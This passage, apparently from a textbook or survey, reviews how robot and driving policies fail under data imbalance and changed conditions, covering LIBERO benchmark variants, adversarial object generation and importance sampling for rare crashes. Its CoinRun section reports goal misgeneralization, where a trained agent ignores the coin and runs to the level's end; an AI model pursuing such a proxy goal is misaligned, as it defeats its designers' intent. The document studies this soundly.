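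The curve also doesn't apply to omitted situations, such as darkness when all the demonstrations come from daylight.

### Training on uneven data

Large collections of demonstrations usually contain many examples of a few tasks and few examples of the rest. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how this imbalance affects a policy that has to perform all the tasks. They chose ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or a wine bottle on a rack, and built two training sets. The balanced set has 38 to 47 demonstrations of each task. The uneven set has 46 demonstrations of the most common task, falling to five of the rarest. They trained the same small VLA on each set and tested each trained version in 90 runs per task.

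To find out where the runs failed, Zhu and colleagues divided each one into two phases. In the approach phase, the arm moves close to the object, and in the execution phase, it does everything else. The averages for the seven rarer tasks are:

| Training set | Failed during the approach | Failed during execution | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 13% | 44% | 43% |
| Uneven | 44% | 41% | 15% |

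The study averaged the ratios for the seven tasks and found that uneven data made failure during the approach 4.0 times as likely. Among runs that reached execution, it made failure at that stage 1.6 times as likely. In the most extreme case, putting a bowl on top of a cabinet, approach failures rose from 10% to 93% of runs, and no run succeeded. Zhu and colleagues conclude that scarce data damages the policy's spatial reasoning.

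The ratios make the difference between the phases look larger than it is, because a failure rate of 51% can't double, whereas one of 13% can rise more than sevenfold. Execution also became much less reliable with uneven data. Of the runs that reached the object, 73% failed, up from 51% with balanced data, but fewer runs got that far.

It is also unclear how much of the drop in performance came from unevenness, because the uneven set had only 154 demonstrations, while the other had 435. The most common task had 46 demonstrations in both sets, yet its success rate fell from 78.9% to 56.7%. A better comparison would use a balanced set of 154 demonstrations, or about 15 per task.

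The usual remedy for uneven data is to show the rare examples more often during training. Three versions of this remedy hardly changed the average success rate over all ten tasks, which was 26.5% without it and 25.1% to 27.1% with it. Repeating five demonstrations doesn't show the arm any new positions. Zhu and colleagues instead took recordings of the arm approaching an object in a common task and replaced the object with one from a rare task. This raised average success to 36.1% in simulation, and from 39.1% to 54.1% in six tasks on a real robot. The edited recordings helped only when the instructions also named the approach as a separate phase.

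Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, repeated the simulated comparison with the same model and the same number of demonstrations. Most of the rare tasks again did worse with uneven data. But the most common task did better, succeeding 68.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% with balanced data, the opposite of the first result. The average with uneven data was 40.8%, well above the 26.5% found by Zhu and colleagues, and their remedy raised it by only four percentage points instead of nearly ten. The figures for individual tasks evidently depend on details of training or testing that differ between the two papers.

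Chen and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that suggests why rare tasks fail. One object stood on each side of a container, and an instruction told the robot which to pick up. The researchers kept the number of demonstrations for one object fixed and gradually reduced the number for the other, until the ratio was 20 to 1. As the imbalance grew, the robot more often started towards the common object when told to pick up the rare one. Swapping which object was common reversed the bias, so the robot didn't simply prefer one side. Hiding the relevant parts of the image made the bias stronger. When the policy can't connect the instruction to what the camera shows, it appears to fall back on the most frequent movement in training.

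They therefore train the policy to depend more on the relevant parts of the image. During training, a program hides the 10% of image patches that matter most to both the instruction and the action, and compares the policy's predictions with and without them. The policy then learns from the difference, with more weight on tasks with few demonstrations.

### Uneven coverage of one task

The same imbalance can occur within a single task. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the instruction "put the green block into the box" and changed only the other objects in the scene. The training set had 50 demonstrations in the most common scene, then 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 in progressively rarer ones. Success rates were generally lower in the rarer scenes, both in simulation and on real robots. The remedy raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 37.6% in simulation and from 28.5% to 34.3%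 on real robots.

This is closer to the delivery robot's problem than the comparison between tasks is, because the goal stays the same and only the environment changes. But the scenes also differed in complexity. Both policies had learned from uneven data, so the results don't show how much of the decline came from scarce data. About two thirds of the runs failed even with the remedy.

### A coin that was always at the end

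If the training environments omit a situation entirely, a policy can learn the wrong rule without making any mistakes in training. A clear example comes from the computer game CoinRun, where the policy controls a game character rather than a robot. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a coin at the right end without hitting any obstacles. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A program can generate any number of levels, so researchers can control exactly what the policy encounters.

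In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still made its way competently through the levels but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They distinguish this failure from a lack of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

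*CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end. "Collect the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every level, so the training data couldn't distinguish between the two rules, and more levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped. When the coin was placed randomly, the trained agent collected it in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. A character running to the right often hits the coin in passing, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence that it had learned to look for coins. It continued past coins that weren't in its way.

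Varying the coin's position during training solved most of the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent ignored the coin less often when more of the training levels placed it randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent also handled coins placed anywhere else in the level. The training levels only needed enough coin positions to make collecting the coin a better rule than running to the end. This fix depended on someone first noticing that the coin's position never varied in the original training levels.

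### A change that the camera can't see

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which a robot arm has to tuck a box into place. Some demonstrations show the arm sliding the box. The researchers then shifted the distribution of mass inside the box. The change was imperceptible but made sliding unreliable. More camera images of the box would not have helped the policy detect the change, because they would have looked the same before and after.

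The remedy was to choose the demonstrations again, based on the policy's results. The method has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it several times, and give each run a value of +1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For each demonstration, estimate how giving it slightly more weight in training would change the probability of the actions the policy took. A technique called influence functions does this without retraining the policy for every demonstration.
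4. Add up these effects, multiplied by the value of the run. A demonstration scores high if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and low if it did so for failed runs. Keep the highest-scoring demonstrations and retrain.

Agia and colleagues report that this selection can identify strategies that remain reliable after a shift. Every demonstration in the original set had succeeded, so removing failures would not have helped. In simulated tests on a standard benchmark, policies trained on less than a third of the data, chosen this way, matched the best published policies of the same type.

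Selecting demonstrations this way works only if sliding fails in some of the test runs. If the company tests only boxes with the original distribution of mass, sliding will keep succeeding and its score won't drop. The data must also contain demonstrations of another strategy, because the arm can't learn to lift from demonstrations of sliding alone.

### Adding difficult environments on purpose

Engineers can vary the training environments before deployment, even without knowing which changes the robot will meet. The simplest method is domain randomisation, in which engineers list features such as texture, lighting or shape, and a program gives each one a random value in every simulated training environment. The policy then can't rely on any one value, just as the CoinRun agent couldn't rely on one position of the coin. For grasping, the program can also join simple shapes at random to make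 new objects.

Many of these objects look nothing like real ones, and the program has no information about which ones the policy handles poorly. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, Ren and Majumdar (2021) therefore generate objects by changing existing ones in ways that should make the policy fail. They first run the policy on every training object and record the cost, a score that is higher when the policy does worse. They then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each object into a short list of numbers and can turn the list back into an object. They also train a second network to predict the cost from the list, limiting how quickly its prediction can change as the numbers change.

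The program then adjusts the numbers for an existing object step by step to raise the predicted cost, stopping when that cost has risen by a fifth of its range over the training set. A mug, for example, may get a smaller opening. The autoencoder turns the new numbers into an object, and the policy trains on the enlarged set. Ren and Majumdar repeat this for 30 rounds. A penalty on large changes keeps the new objects fairly realistic and corresponds to a limit on the Wasserstein distance. But their robust bound applies to the predicted cost, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the robot will fail.

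In the main test, a robot arm learned to pick up simulated objects and then tried to grasp 40 common real ones. The table compares the method with three alternatives: no added objects, domain randomisation, and EGAD, a published set of objects of varying difficulty. For real objects, each method's figures combine 120 grasps by three policies.

| Objects added to training | Success on simulated training objects | Success on real objects | Training time |
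|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 84.2% | 4 hours |
| Domain randomisation | 86.6% | 90.0% | 8 hours |
| EGAD | 87.5% | 90.8% | 4 hours |
| Adversarial generation | 91.1% | 96.7% | 6 hours |

Training with adversarially generated objects resulted in four failures in 120 grasps, compared with 12 for domain randomisation and 19 without added objects. All the policies were tested on the same 40 objects, so the results are less certain than they would be with 120 different ones. The results also don't show how well the policies would grasp soft or transparent objects.

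### Whether the gains carry over, and what they cost

The real objects were not in the generated training set, so some of the gains carried over beyond it. *MolmoB0T* (2026) supports this on a larger scale. It trained policies on scenes that a program assembled from many simulated objects, and the policies worked on real robots without any real demonstrations. *Physical AI* describes a similar result for robot bodies. Training on bodies generated by a program helped a policy control unfamiliar ones more than extra data from a fixed set of bodies did, and the best policy worked on two real walking robots.

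The gains can be small when the new cases differ in a way that makes the task much harder. Ren and Majumdar also trained a simulated pendulum to swing up and balance, using a camera that moves with it and faces a coloured landmark on a backdrop. They measured reward on a scale where 1 matches a policy that knows the pendulum's exact position and speed. Without added images, the policy scored 0.892 with ordinary landmarks and 0.359 when the landmark was closer to the centre. Adversarial generation raised the second score only to 0.432. The gains with smaller, larger and more distant landmarks were about the same size.

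Generated cases also inherit the gaps in the training data. Ren and Majumdar acknowledge that their method learns possible changes from the training set, and suggest letting engineers specify others. An autoencoder trained only on dry pavements can't be expected to produce icy ones. Domain randomisation can include ice, but only if someone chooses slipperiness as a feature to vary. With either method, someone still has to think of the omitted situation or find it some other way, although the CoinRun result shows that limited variation in the right feature can be enough.

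The effect on ordinary cases differs between tasks. The pendulum's reward with ordinary landmarks fell from 0.892 to 0.858, more than variation between training runs can explain. In grasping, adversarial generation slightly improved success on the original objects, while domain randomisation slightly reduced it. Ren and Majumdar suggest that the adversarial objects may have made a better sequence of exercises. They also cite earlier work in which policies trained on random shapes were worse at grasping realistic objects than policies trained on the same number of realistic ones.

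Adding too many generated cases can cancel part of the benefit. When Zhu and colleagues added three artificial approach recordings per task, average success rose from 26.5% to 28.8%. It reached 36.1% with six recordings but fell to 32.0% with nine. They suspect that, because the added recordings all stop once the arm has reached the object, too small a share of the training set showed what comes afterwards.

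## Experiments that change the test conditions

Researchers can also leave a trained policy unchanged and alter the test conditions. They might turn a camera by a few degrees, change the lighting or start the robot's arm in a different position. Such changes may be common in use, but demonstrations from one laboratory or simulator may contain none of them.

### The standard LIBERO tasks

LIBERO, a standard benchmark for VLAs, simulates a robot arm doing household tasks. Researchers usually test on 40 tasks in four groups of ten. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists them all. In the Spatial group, the arm has to pick up a black bowl, for instance from the stove or from beside a cookie box, and put it on a plate. In the Object group, it has to put a named grocery, such as butter or ketchup, into a basket. The Goal group includes turning on a stove and putting a wine bottle on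 a rack. Tasks in the Long group have several steps, such as putting a mug in the microwave and then closing the microwave door.

Each task has 50 fixed starting arrangements, so a full test takes 2,000 runs. Recent policies succeed almost every time. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six of them and found success rates between 96.5% and 98.1%, a range too narrow to rank them reliably.

### Seven factors and 10,030 variants

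Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the same tasks in seven ways:

- **Camera view:** the fixed camera moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees.
- **Robot starting position:** the arm's joints start at different angles.
- **Object layout:** unfamiliar objects appear on the table, or the target object moves.
- **Instruction:** a language model rewrites the instruction, for example by describing a plate as a flat surface for holding food.
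- **Lighting:** the light changes in colour, direction, highlights or shadows.
- **Background:** the walls, floor or table get a different texture.
- **Image noise:** blur or fog degrades the camera images.

The benchmark began as 14,000 task variants, each with one altered factor. Variants that all or most of the test models could solve were removed, and 10,030 remained after the types of change were balanced. A policy gets one attempt at each. Removing easy variants should make the benchmark harder than a random sample of changes, but the effect was small for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the ten VLAs tested, whose average success rate over the seven factors fell from 71.0% to 69.9%.

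For a newer evaluation in *RoboSeed* (October 2026), Ma, Chen and colleagues trained a VLA called ABot-M0 on the standard LIBERO tasks and then ran it on the variants without further training. The table compares its success rates with those of two policies from the 2025 tests.

| Condition | Variants | π0 (2025) | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | ABot-M0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | – | 94.2% | 97.6% | 96.75% |
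| Robot starting position | 1,550 | 6.0% | 21.7% | 60.77% |
| Camera view | 1,599 | 13.8% | 55.6% | 65.67% |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 68.9% | 68.7% | 79.08% |
| Instruction | 1,537 | 58.8% | 81.0% | 83.86% |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 79.0% | 78.6% | 90.19% |
| Background | 1,076 | 81.4% | 91.0% | 94.05% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.92% |
| All variants | 10,030 | 53.6% | 67.9% | 80.03% |

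ABot-M0 did far better than the older policies when the arm started in a new position, but it still failed in 39% of those runs. It failed in 34% of runs with a changed camera view and only 5% with changed lighting. Ma and colleagues warn that some categories contain harder variants than others, so these gaps don't prove that camera changes are inherently harder than lighting changes.

### Why some changes do little harm

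Lighting mainly affects the fixed camera, and many policies also receive close-up images from a camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's images with black frames, three policies still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of runs. When both cameras' images were black, success fell almost to zero. Changed lighting lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 11 percentage points with the wrist camera and by 27 points without it.

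Rewritten instructions also did little harm to some policies, apparently because those policies made little use of the instructions. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before on the Object tasks. When the instruction named butter instead of the original target, alphabet soup, the robot still picked up the soup. Several policies also performed well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target had moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned the usual positions of objects rather than how to recognize them.

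LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of the tasks, tests this more directly by either swapping the positions of objects or changing the object that the instruction names. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *APT* that OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded and that the newer π0.5 succeeded in 11% of runs. They raised the figure to 27% by first training the action-generating part of the network without instructions, then adding them. A high score for rewritten instructions may therefore mean only that a policy ignores them.

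### How far newer policies have improved

Several 2026 policies that were not trained on altered scenes do better than ABot-M0 on the variants. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5% success, compared with 99.0% on the standard tasks. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1% for a policy that receives a demonstration of the task as part of its input. The demonstration helped most with changed camera views, where success was 23.5 points higher than for a similar policy. It hardly helped with changed layouts, because the positions in the demonstration no longer matched the scene. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reached about 86.7%.

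The weak points differ between policies. In *PLaW-VLA* (2026), success was 73.5% with changed starting positions but 41.5% with changed camera views. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 96.2% for starting positions and 87.8% overall, but only 60.9% for camera views and 58.4% for layouts. It was trained on what the paper calls "the official demonstrations", which could mean the standard set or the altered one. In *Leap-VLA* (2026), success was higher for camera views (77.2%) than for starting positions (68.4%). Its overall rate of 69.2% implies an average of about 63% for instructions, lighting, backgrounds and layouts, so lighting and background changes are not always among the easier ones.

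Progress is also uneven within the benchmark. Fei and colleagues graded each variant by how many of four 2025 policies solved it. The Leap-VLA policy succeeded on 53.3% of the variants that none of the four had solved, but failed on 19.6% of those that all four had solved. With only one attempt per variant, some of these reversals may be due to chance.

Small samples can make progress look more certain than it is. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) raised an agent's success rate from 86.7% to 95.8% by giving it video clips of demonstrations, but tested it on only about 120 variants. The largest gain, from 76.5% to 94.1% under changed lighting, amounts to three more successes in 17 runs.

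### Training on the altered conditions

Training on similar alterations can raise the scores much further. Fei and colleagues replayed the recorded LIBERO movements in altered scenes and kept more than 20,000 successful runs as new demonstrations. After OpenVLA-OFT was trained on them, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera views, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting positions.

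The new training set contained no changed starting positions. It also contained no moved targets, because the automatic method could not produce reliable demonstrations of them. Replaying an old movement generally works only if the arm and the target start where they did before. Adding data this way therefore fixed the camera problem but left the starting-position problem mostly unsolved.

The camera test was also fairly close to the new training data, since the angles differed by only 5 degrees. The 92.8% result shows that the policy can handle views near those it has learned, but the test didn't measure how it would do with a very different view.

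ZimaBlue improved similarly after training on LIBERO-Plus data. Its success rate with changed camera views rose from 58.1% to 95.4%, and its overall score rose by 5.3 points to 92.0%. That score isn't comparable with ABot-M0's 80.03%, which measures how a policy copes with changes that weren't in its LIBERO training.

Training on altered camera views can also harm performance on the standard tasks. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained on the usual view succeeded in 91.1% of standard runs but 16.8% of runs with a changed camera. Training on LIBERO-Plus camera data raised success with a changed camera to 74.7% but lowered success on standard runs to 78.7%. The researchers avoided this loss by rendering the same moments from different cameras and training the policy to choose consistent actions across those views. This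 policy succeeded in 94.2% of standard runs and 87.2% of runs with a changed camera.

### Changes to the robot itself

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot and its set-up. They varied 11 properties at five levels of severity and tested nine policies in a total of 881,500 runs. Some changes, such as a different table height, are visible to the cameras. Four leave the images unchanged: a misalignment between the camera's and the arm's coordinates, commands that move the arm too far or not far enough, a controller that runs at the wrong speed, and errors in the arm position reported to the policy.

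Across the eight policies tested on all four groups of tasks, success fell from 93.2% with the standard set-up to 91.4% at the mildest level of change, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the most severe. At the middle level, moving the fixed camera reduced success the most, to 44.8%.

Cui and colleagues also compared OpenVLA-OFT with the version that Fei and colleagues had trained on altered scenes. The table gives success rates averaged over the five levels.

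| Altered property | OpenVLA-OFT | After training on altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera's direction | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Fixed camera's position | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Fixed camera's field of view | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Misalignment between camera and arm | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Controller speed | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| Position of the robot's base | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Table height | 80.3% | 78.5% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that training on visual changes doesn't help with faults that don't appear in the camera image. The figures support the broader conclusion that the policy improved on little besides the kinds of change in its training set. The training also made little difference when the robot's base or the table had moved, even though both changes are visible.

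How a policy controls the arm can matter more than such training. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, whereas many policies output a movement relative to the current position. When the camera and arm were misaligned, X-VLA still succeeded in 96.8% of runs, compared with 97.6% normally. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting its error, while errors in relative movements can add up. However, X-VLA succeeded in only 29.5% of runs when the fixed camera had moved.

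The results of LIBERO-MOR are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues made 22 kinds of change to images, instructions, position readings, actions and surroundings. The success rates of seven policies fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. But even very slight changes had large effects. Light JPEG compression of the images reduced π0.5's success rate from 97% to 74.5%. One extra object on the table reduced it to 75.5%, while five reduced it only to 93%.

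LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG also give different results for errors in the reported position of the robot's hand. In LIBERO-RIG, errors of up to 50 millimetres barely affected π0.5. In LIBERO-MOR, its success fell to 68.5% with 10-millimetre errors and 31% with 50-millimetre errors. A difference in the test set-ups other than the named changes may explain these results. Until someone finds it, LIBERO-MOR is weak evidence about which changes are the most dangerous.

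### Tests on physical robots

Researchers have made similar changes on physical robots, but with far fewer runs. *Breaking the Vision-Action Shortcut* (2026) tested the VLA MolmoAct2 on three tasks, with 30 runs in each altered condition. The model succeeded 16 times under changed lighting, 15 times with distracting objects and 9 times when the robot had only its top camera. A modified training method raised these numbers to 21, 19 and 14.

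In each condition, the gain on one task is larger than the total gain across all three. With only the top camera, successes at cleaning a table with a dustpan rose from one in ten runs to eight. The other two tasks together must therefore have fallen from eight successes to six. Ten runs per task are too few to show whether the new method helps in general.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trained policies in simulation and tested them on a physical arm with changed backgrounds, lighting and objects. Distracting objects reduced performance the most and lighting the least. The lighting result agrees with *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which concludes from earlier benchmarks that policies are usually more sensitive to camera views and starting positions than to lighting and backgrounds. The result for distracting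 objects differs from Fei and colleagues' finding that several policies were largely unaffected by them.

Lighting changes in physical tests are often mild. *GuidedVLA* (2026) used coloured lamps but kept the target objects clearly visible, and *WISE* (2026) switched off the workstation's lamp. Such tests show little about how a delivery robot that has learned only from daytime trips would work after dark.

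### Why a benchmark average is not a deployment failure rate

RoboSeed's 80.03% success rate is for an artificial mix of conditions. Every run has one altered factor, which is the camera view in 16% of runs. Chen and colleagues make the same point about LIBERO-MOR, which gives all 22 changes equal weight. For a robot that often has communication delays, the results for delays matter more.

Engineers who know how often each condition occurs in deployment can reweight benchmark results to match. If the camera has moved in a fraction q of runs and conditions are otherwise standard, ABot-M0's expected success rate is 0.9675 × (1−q) + 0.6567 × q.

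| Share of runs with a moved camera | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success rate | 96.8% | 96.4% | 93.6% | 81.2% | 65.7% |

The success rate might be near 96% at a company that bolts its cameras down and checks them daily, but near 81% at one that often remounts them.

As with training results, the weights are enough only if cameras in use move in the same ways as those in the benchmark. A knock may turn a camera by only two degrees, but many LIBERO-Plus variants move the camera much more.

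The 65.67% success rate is an average over many camera positions. ABot-M0 might succeed about two times in three in every variant, or always succeed in two thirds of the variants and always fail in the rest. RoboSeed has only one run per variant, so its data fit both explanations.

### Untested changes and combinations

These experiments can find a weakness only if a designer thinks of the change that causes it. Fei and colleagues chose the seven factors in LIBERO-Plus after reviewing earlier benchmarks, but LIBERO-RIG later found large performance losses from changes in controller speed and camera calibration, which LIBERO-Plus doesn't vary. A benchmark can also change something by accident. *ELMO* (2026) points out that the instructions for some LIBERO-Plus variants can include parts of the file name, such as a camera identifier, and removes this text before testing. If the text stays in,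 a test of a new camera view also tests how the policy handles a strange instruction.

Success in simulation may not carry over to physical robots either. LIBERO-RIG uses one simulated robot arm, and the physical tests use different policies, tasks and changes to the test conditions, so these results don't show how accurately a LIBERO score predicts success on a real robot.

Most of the tests also change only one factor at a time, although a robot in use may have a moved camera and an unusual starting position together. If the two changes affected success independently, the success rate with both would be the product of the two separate rates divided by the standard rate. For ABot-M0, this is 0.6567 × 0.6077 / 0.9675, or about 41%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per pair, and the model consistently did worse than this rule predicts. If ABot-M0 behaves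 the same way, its success rate with both changes would be below 41%.

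## Searching for failures before deployment

Benchmarks test every policy on the same list of changes. Engineers can also search, usually in simulation, for the conditions in which a particular policy fails. They may want to find failures to fix, or to estimate how often the policy will fail in deployment.

Estimating the failure rate requires an extra step. Suppose the delivery company simulates 10,000 trips and puts a construction barrier in half of them. It will soon discover that its robot often fails at barriers. But barriers are rare on real streets, so a much larger share of trips will fail in the simulation than in reality, and the company has to correct for this before using the count as a failure rate.

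### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes this correction. It uses the same probability ratios as importance weighting, but engineers choose the sampling distribution themselves instead of accepting whatever their training set contains. For N simulated runs, the formula is:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

- xᵢ is the environment in run i, and F(xᵢ) is 1 if the robot fails there and 0 otherwise.
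- P(xᵢ) is the environment's probability in deployment.
- Q(xᵢ) is the probability with which the engineers simulate it.

If Q makes an environment 500 times as common as it is in deployment, each failure there counts as 1/500 of a failure. The two factors cancel, so on average the estimate equals the failure rate under P. This again requires overlap, but only for environments where the robot can fail.

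Suppose barriers block 0.1% of trips, and the robot fails at 20% of barriers and nowhere else. Its average failure rate is 0.02%. In 10,000 runs with barriers at their normal frequency, it fails about twice, so the estimated failure rate has a relative error of about 71%. If half the runs have barriers, it fails about 1,000 times. Weighting each failure by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 corrects for the extra barriers, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.002/10,000, or 0.02%. The relative error falls to 3%, and sampling at the normal frequency would need about 5.6 million runs to match it.

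The gain applies only to the failures that the engineers sample more often. Suppose the robot also fails in one in 10,000 trips without a barrier, so its true failure rate is about 0.03%. The 5,000 simulated trips without barriers have a 61% chance of containing no such failure, which would leave the estimate near 0.02%. A single failure would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to 0.04%. If the engineers had put a barrier in every run, the estimate would stay at 0.02% no matter how many runs they added.

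The ideal Q would contain only failures, in proportion to their probability in deployment. Every run would have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, so a single run would give the exact rate. But engineers would already have to know the failure rate to construct this distribution, so practical methods try to approximate the ideal Q.

### Dangerous events on a simulated motorway

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system, including the network that interprets its camera images. The simulation covered about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, with five other vehicles around the car under test.

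For P, they trained a set of neural networks to imitate human drivers recorded on that road. Each simulated run draws a driving style from a distribution based on these networks, along with the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds. A run counts as dangerous if the time to collision falls below a threshold, such as 0.14 seconds.

A procedure called the cross-entropy method then learns Q:

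1. Simulate a batch of runs from the current Q, starting with P.
2. Select the most dangerous runs, for instance the worst 1%.
3. Move Q towards these runs, weighting each by its probability ratio.
4. Repeat, tightening the definition of danger until it reaches the chosen threshold.

In the learned distribution, the vehicles behind the car drove 20% faster and other vehicles boxed it in. Sampling from this distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. Because each event has a known probability under P, engineers can also rank the events by how likely they are on the road.

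These speed-ups don't count the runs needed to learn Q. For a policy that relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, learning took 500,000 runs. The final 100,000 runs gave a standard error of 8.9 per million for the rarest event tested, compared with 14.1 for 100,000 plain runs. By the usual formula, 600,000 plain runs would have given a standard error of only about 4.6 per million. For the camera-based policy, the method gave a lower standard error than plain sampling even when the 20,000 learning runs are counted. After 50,000 further runs, the standard error for the rarest event was 1.8 per 100,000, while 70,000 plain runs would have given about 3.9.

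### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling becomes harder as runs get longer, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight is about 14,000, and if it is 0.9, the weight is about 0.00003. A few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reduces this problem by having the surrounding vehicles drive as they do in recorded traffic almost all the time. One of them may make an adversarial move, such as cutting in, only at critical moments, with a probability that a neural network has learned. At all other steps the ratio is 1, so those steps don't affect the weight.

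The network learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that favours low variance in the final estimate. To avoid the noisy gradients that Liu and Feng describe, the researchers remove the safe steps from the training data and join the critical ones together. On a two-lane motorway, this removed 99.8% of the steps. In a separate test where the network only had to cause crashes, it succeeded when trained on the critical steps but made no progress when trained on all the data.

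The method depends on recognising critical moments. To do this, Feng and colleagues roughly estimate the chance that the car will crash within about a second. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to predict similar probabilities for a simulated lunar lander and a two-legged walker. The training data had more than 10,000 ordinary examples for each critical one.

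The table shows how many simulated runs Feng and colleagues needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 metres per run | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 kilometres per run | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

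On the 400-metre motorway, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs in trained traffic and about once in six million runs in natural traffic. Feng and colleagues checked the method by running 234 million simulations in natural traffic. The weighted crash rates from trained traffic matched the results within the precision of the test, both overall and for each type of crash. Reaching this precision takes about 30 crashes in natural traffic but about 290 in trained traffic, because the crashes there have unequal weights. The method still needs far fewer runs because crashes are about 20,000 times as common in trained traffic.

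They also drove a real car with open-source driving software around two test tracks, adding virtual traffic to what the car perceived. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, too many to run as a check on the results.

The method varies only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. Feng and colleagues list four more layers that a full test should include, among them weather and temporary changes to the road. They suggest adding weather by collecting more recordings of natural conditions. Until engineers also add roadworks, a crash rate estimated this way will exclude crashes at construction barriers.

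### Generating rare scenes with world models

Much recent work focuses on widening the range of scenes a simulator can produce. *Learning from Risk* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a generative network with a large language model to create dangerous traffic situations. In two driving simulators, CARLA and SMARTS, these situations challenged driving systems more than those from earlier methods did. This result supports using them to find failures, but it doesn't show how often such situations arise on roads.

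Other developers use world models, which are neural networks that predict how a scene will develop from its current state and a planned action, often as video. Waymo (2026), the driverless car company, announced one based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The company says the model can simulate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, and that it generates both camera and lidar data. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo uses it to train its driving software on unusual cases.

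A generated elephant can look convincing but move unrealistically, and the driving software may not respond to it as it would on the road. The published tests of world models measure different things. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows generated tigers and horses on roads as examples, but calculates its video-quality scores on nuScenes, a dataset of ordinary city driving. *M4World* (2026) used only a few real clips to adapt its model to a rare truck carrying trees. Adding the generated clips to a detector's training data helped it find these trucks without making it much worse at ordinary detection. The result is useful for perception, but the test did not involve driving.

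*OpenLongTail* (2026) trains a driving policy on generated scenes and measures collisions in a simulator where the policy's actions affect what happens next. The cases include cyclists, work zones and uncommon vehicles. The evidence depends on how well the simulator matches real roads. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that the field lacks standard ways to measure how many rare situations a model covers, how plausible they are, and whether they make driving safer. It also warns that steering a generator towards dangerous scenes may produce physically impossible ones.

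### World models that leave out the crash

The world model's training data can omit the failures that engineers want to study. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that standard driving recordings contain almost no crashes, partly because the people who collect the data usually act in time to avoid them. A model trained on these recordings learns how dangerous situations develop almost entirely from cases that ended safely.

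The researchers tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. Each model received the car's actual path and one image from shortly before the impact, but no information about how other road users would move. The researchers also trained a new model on 7,700 clips of ordinary driving and 7,939 clips from an accident collection, of which 6,194 showed crashes. During training, they gave extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users.

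| Generated videos that contain a collision | Vista | GEM | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting 0.5 seconds before a real crash (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
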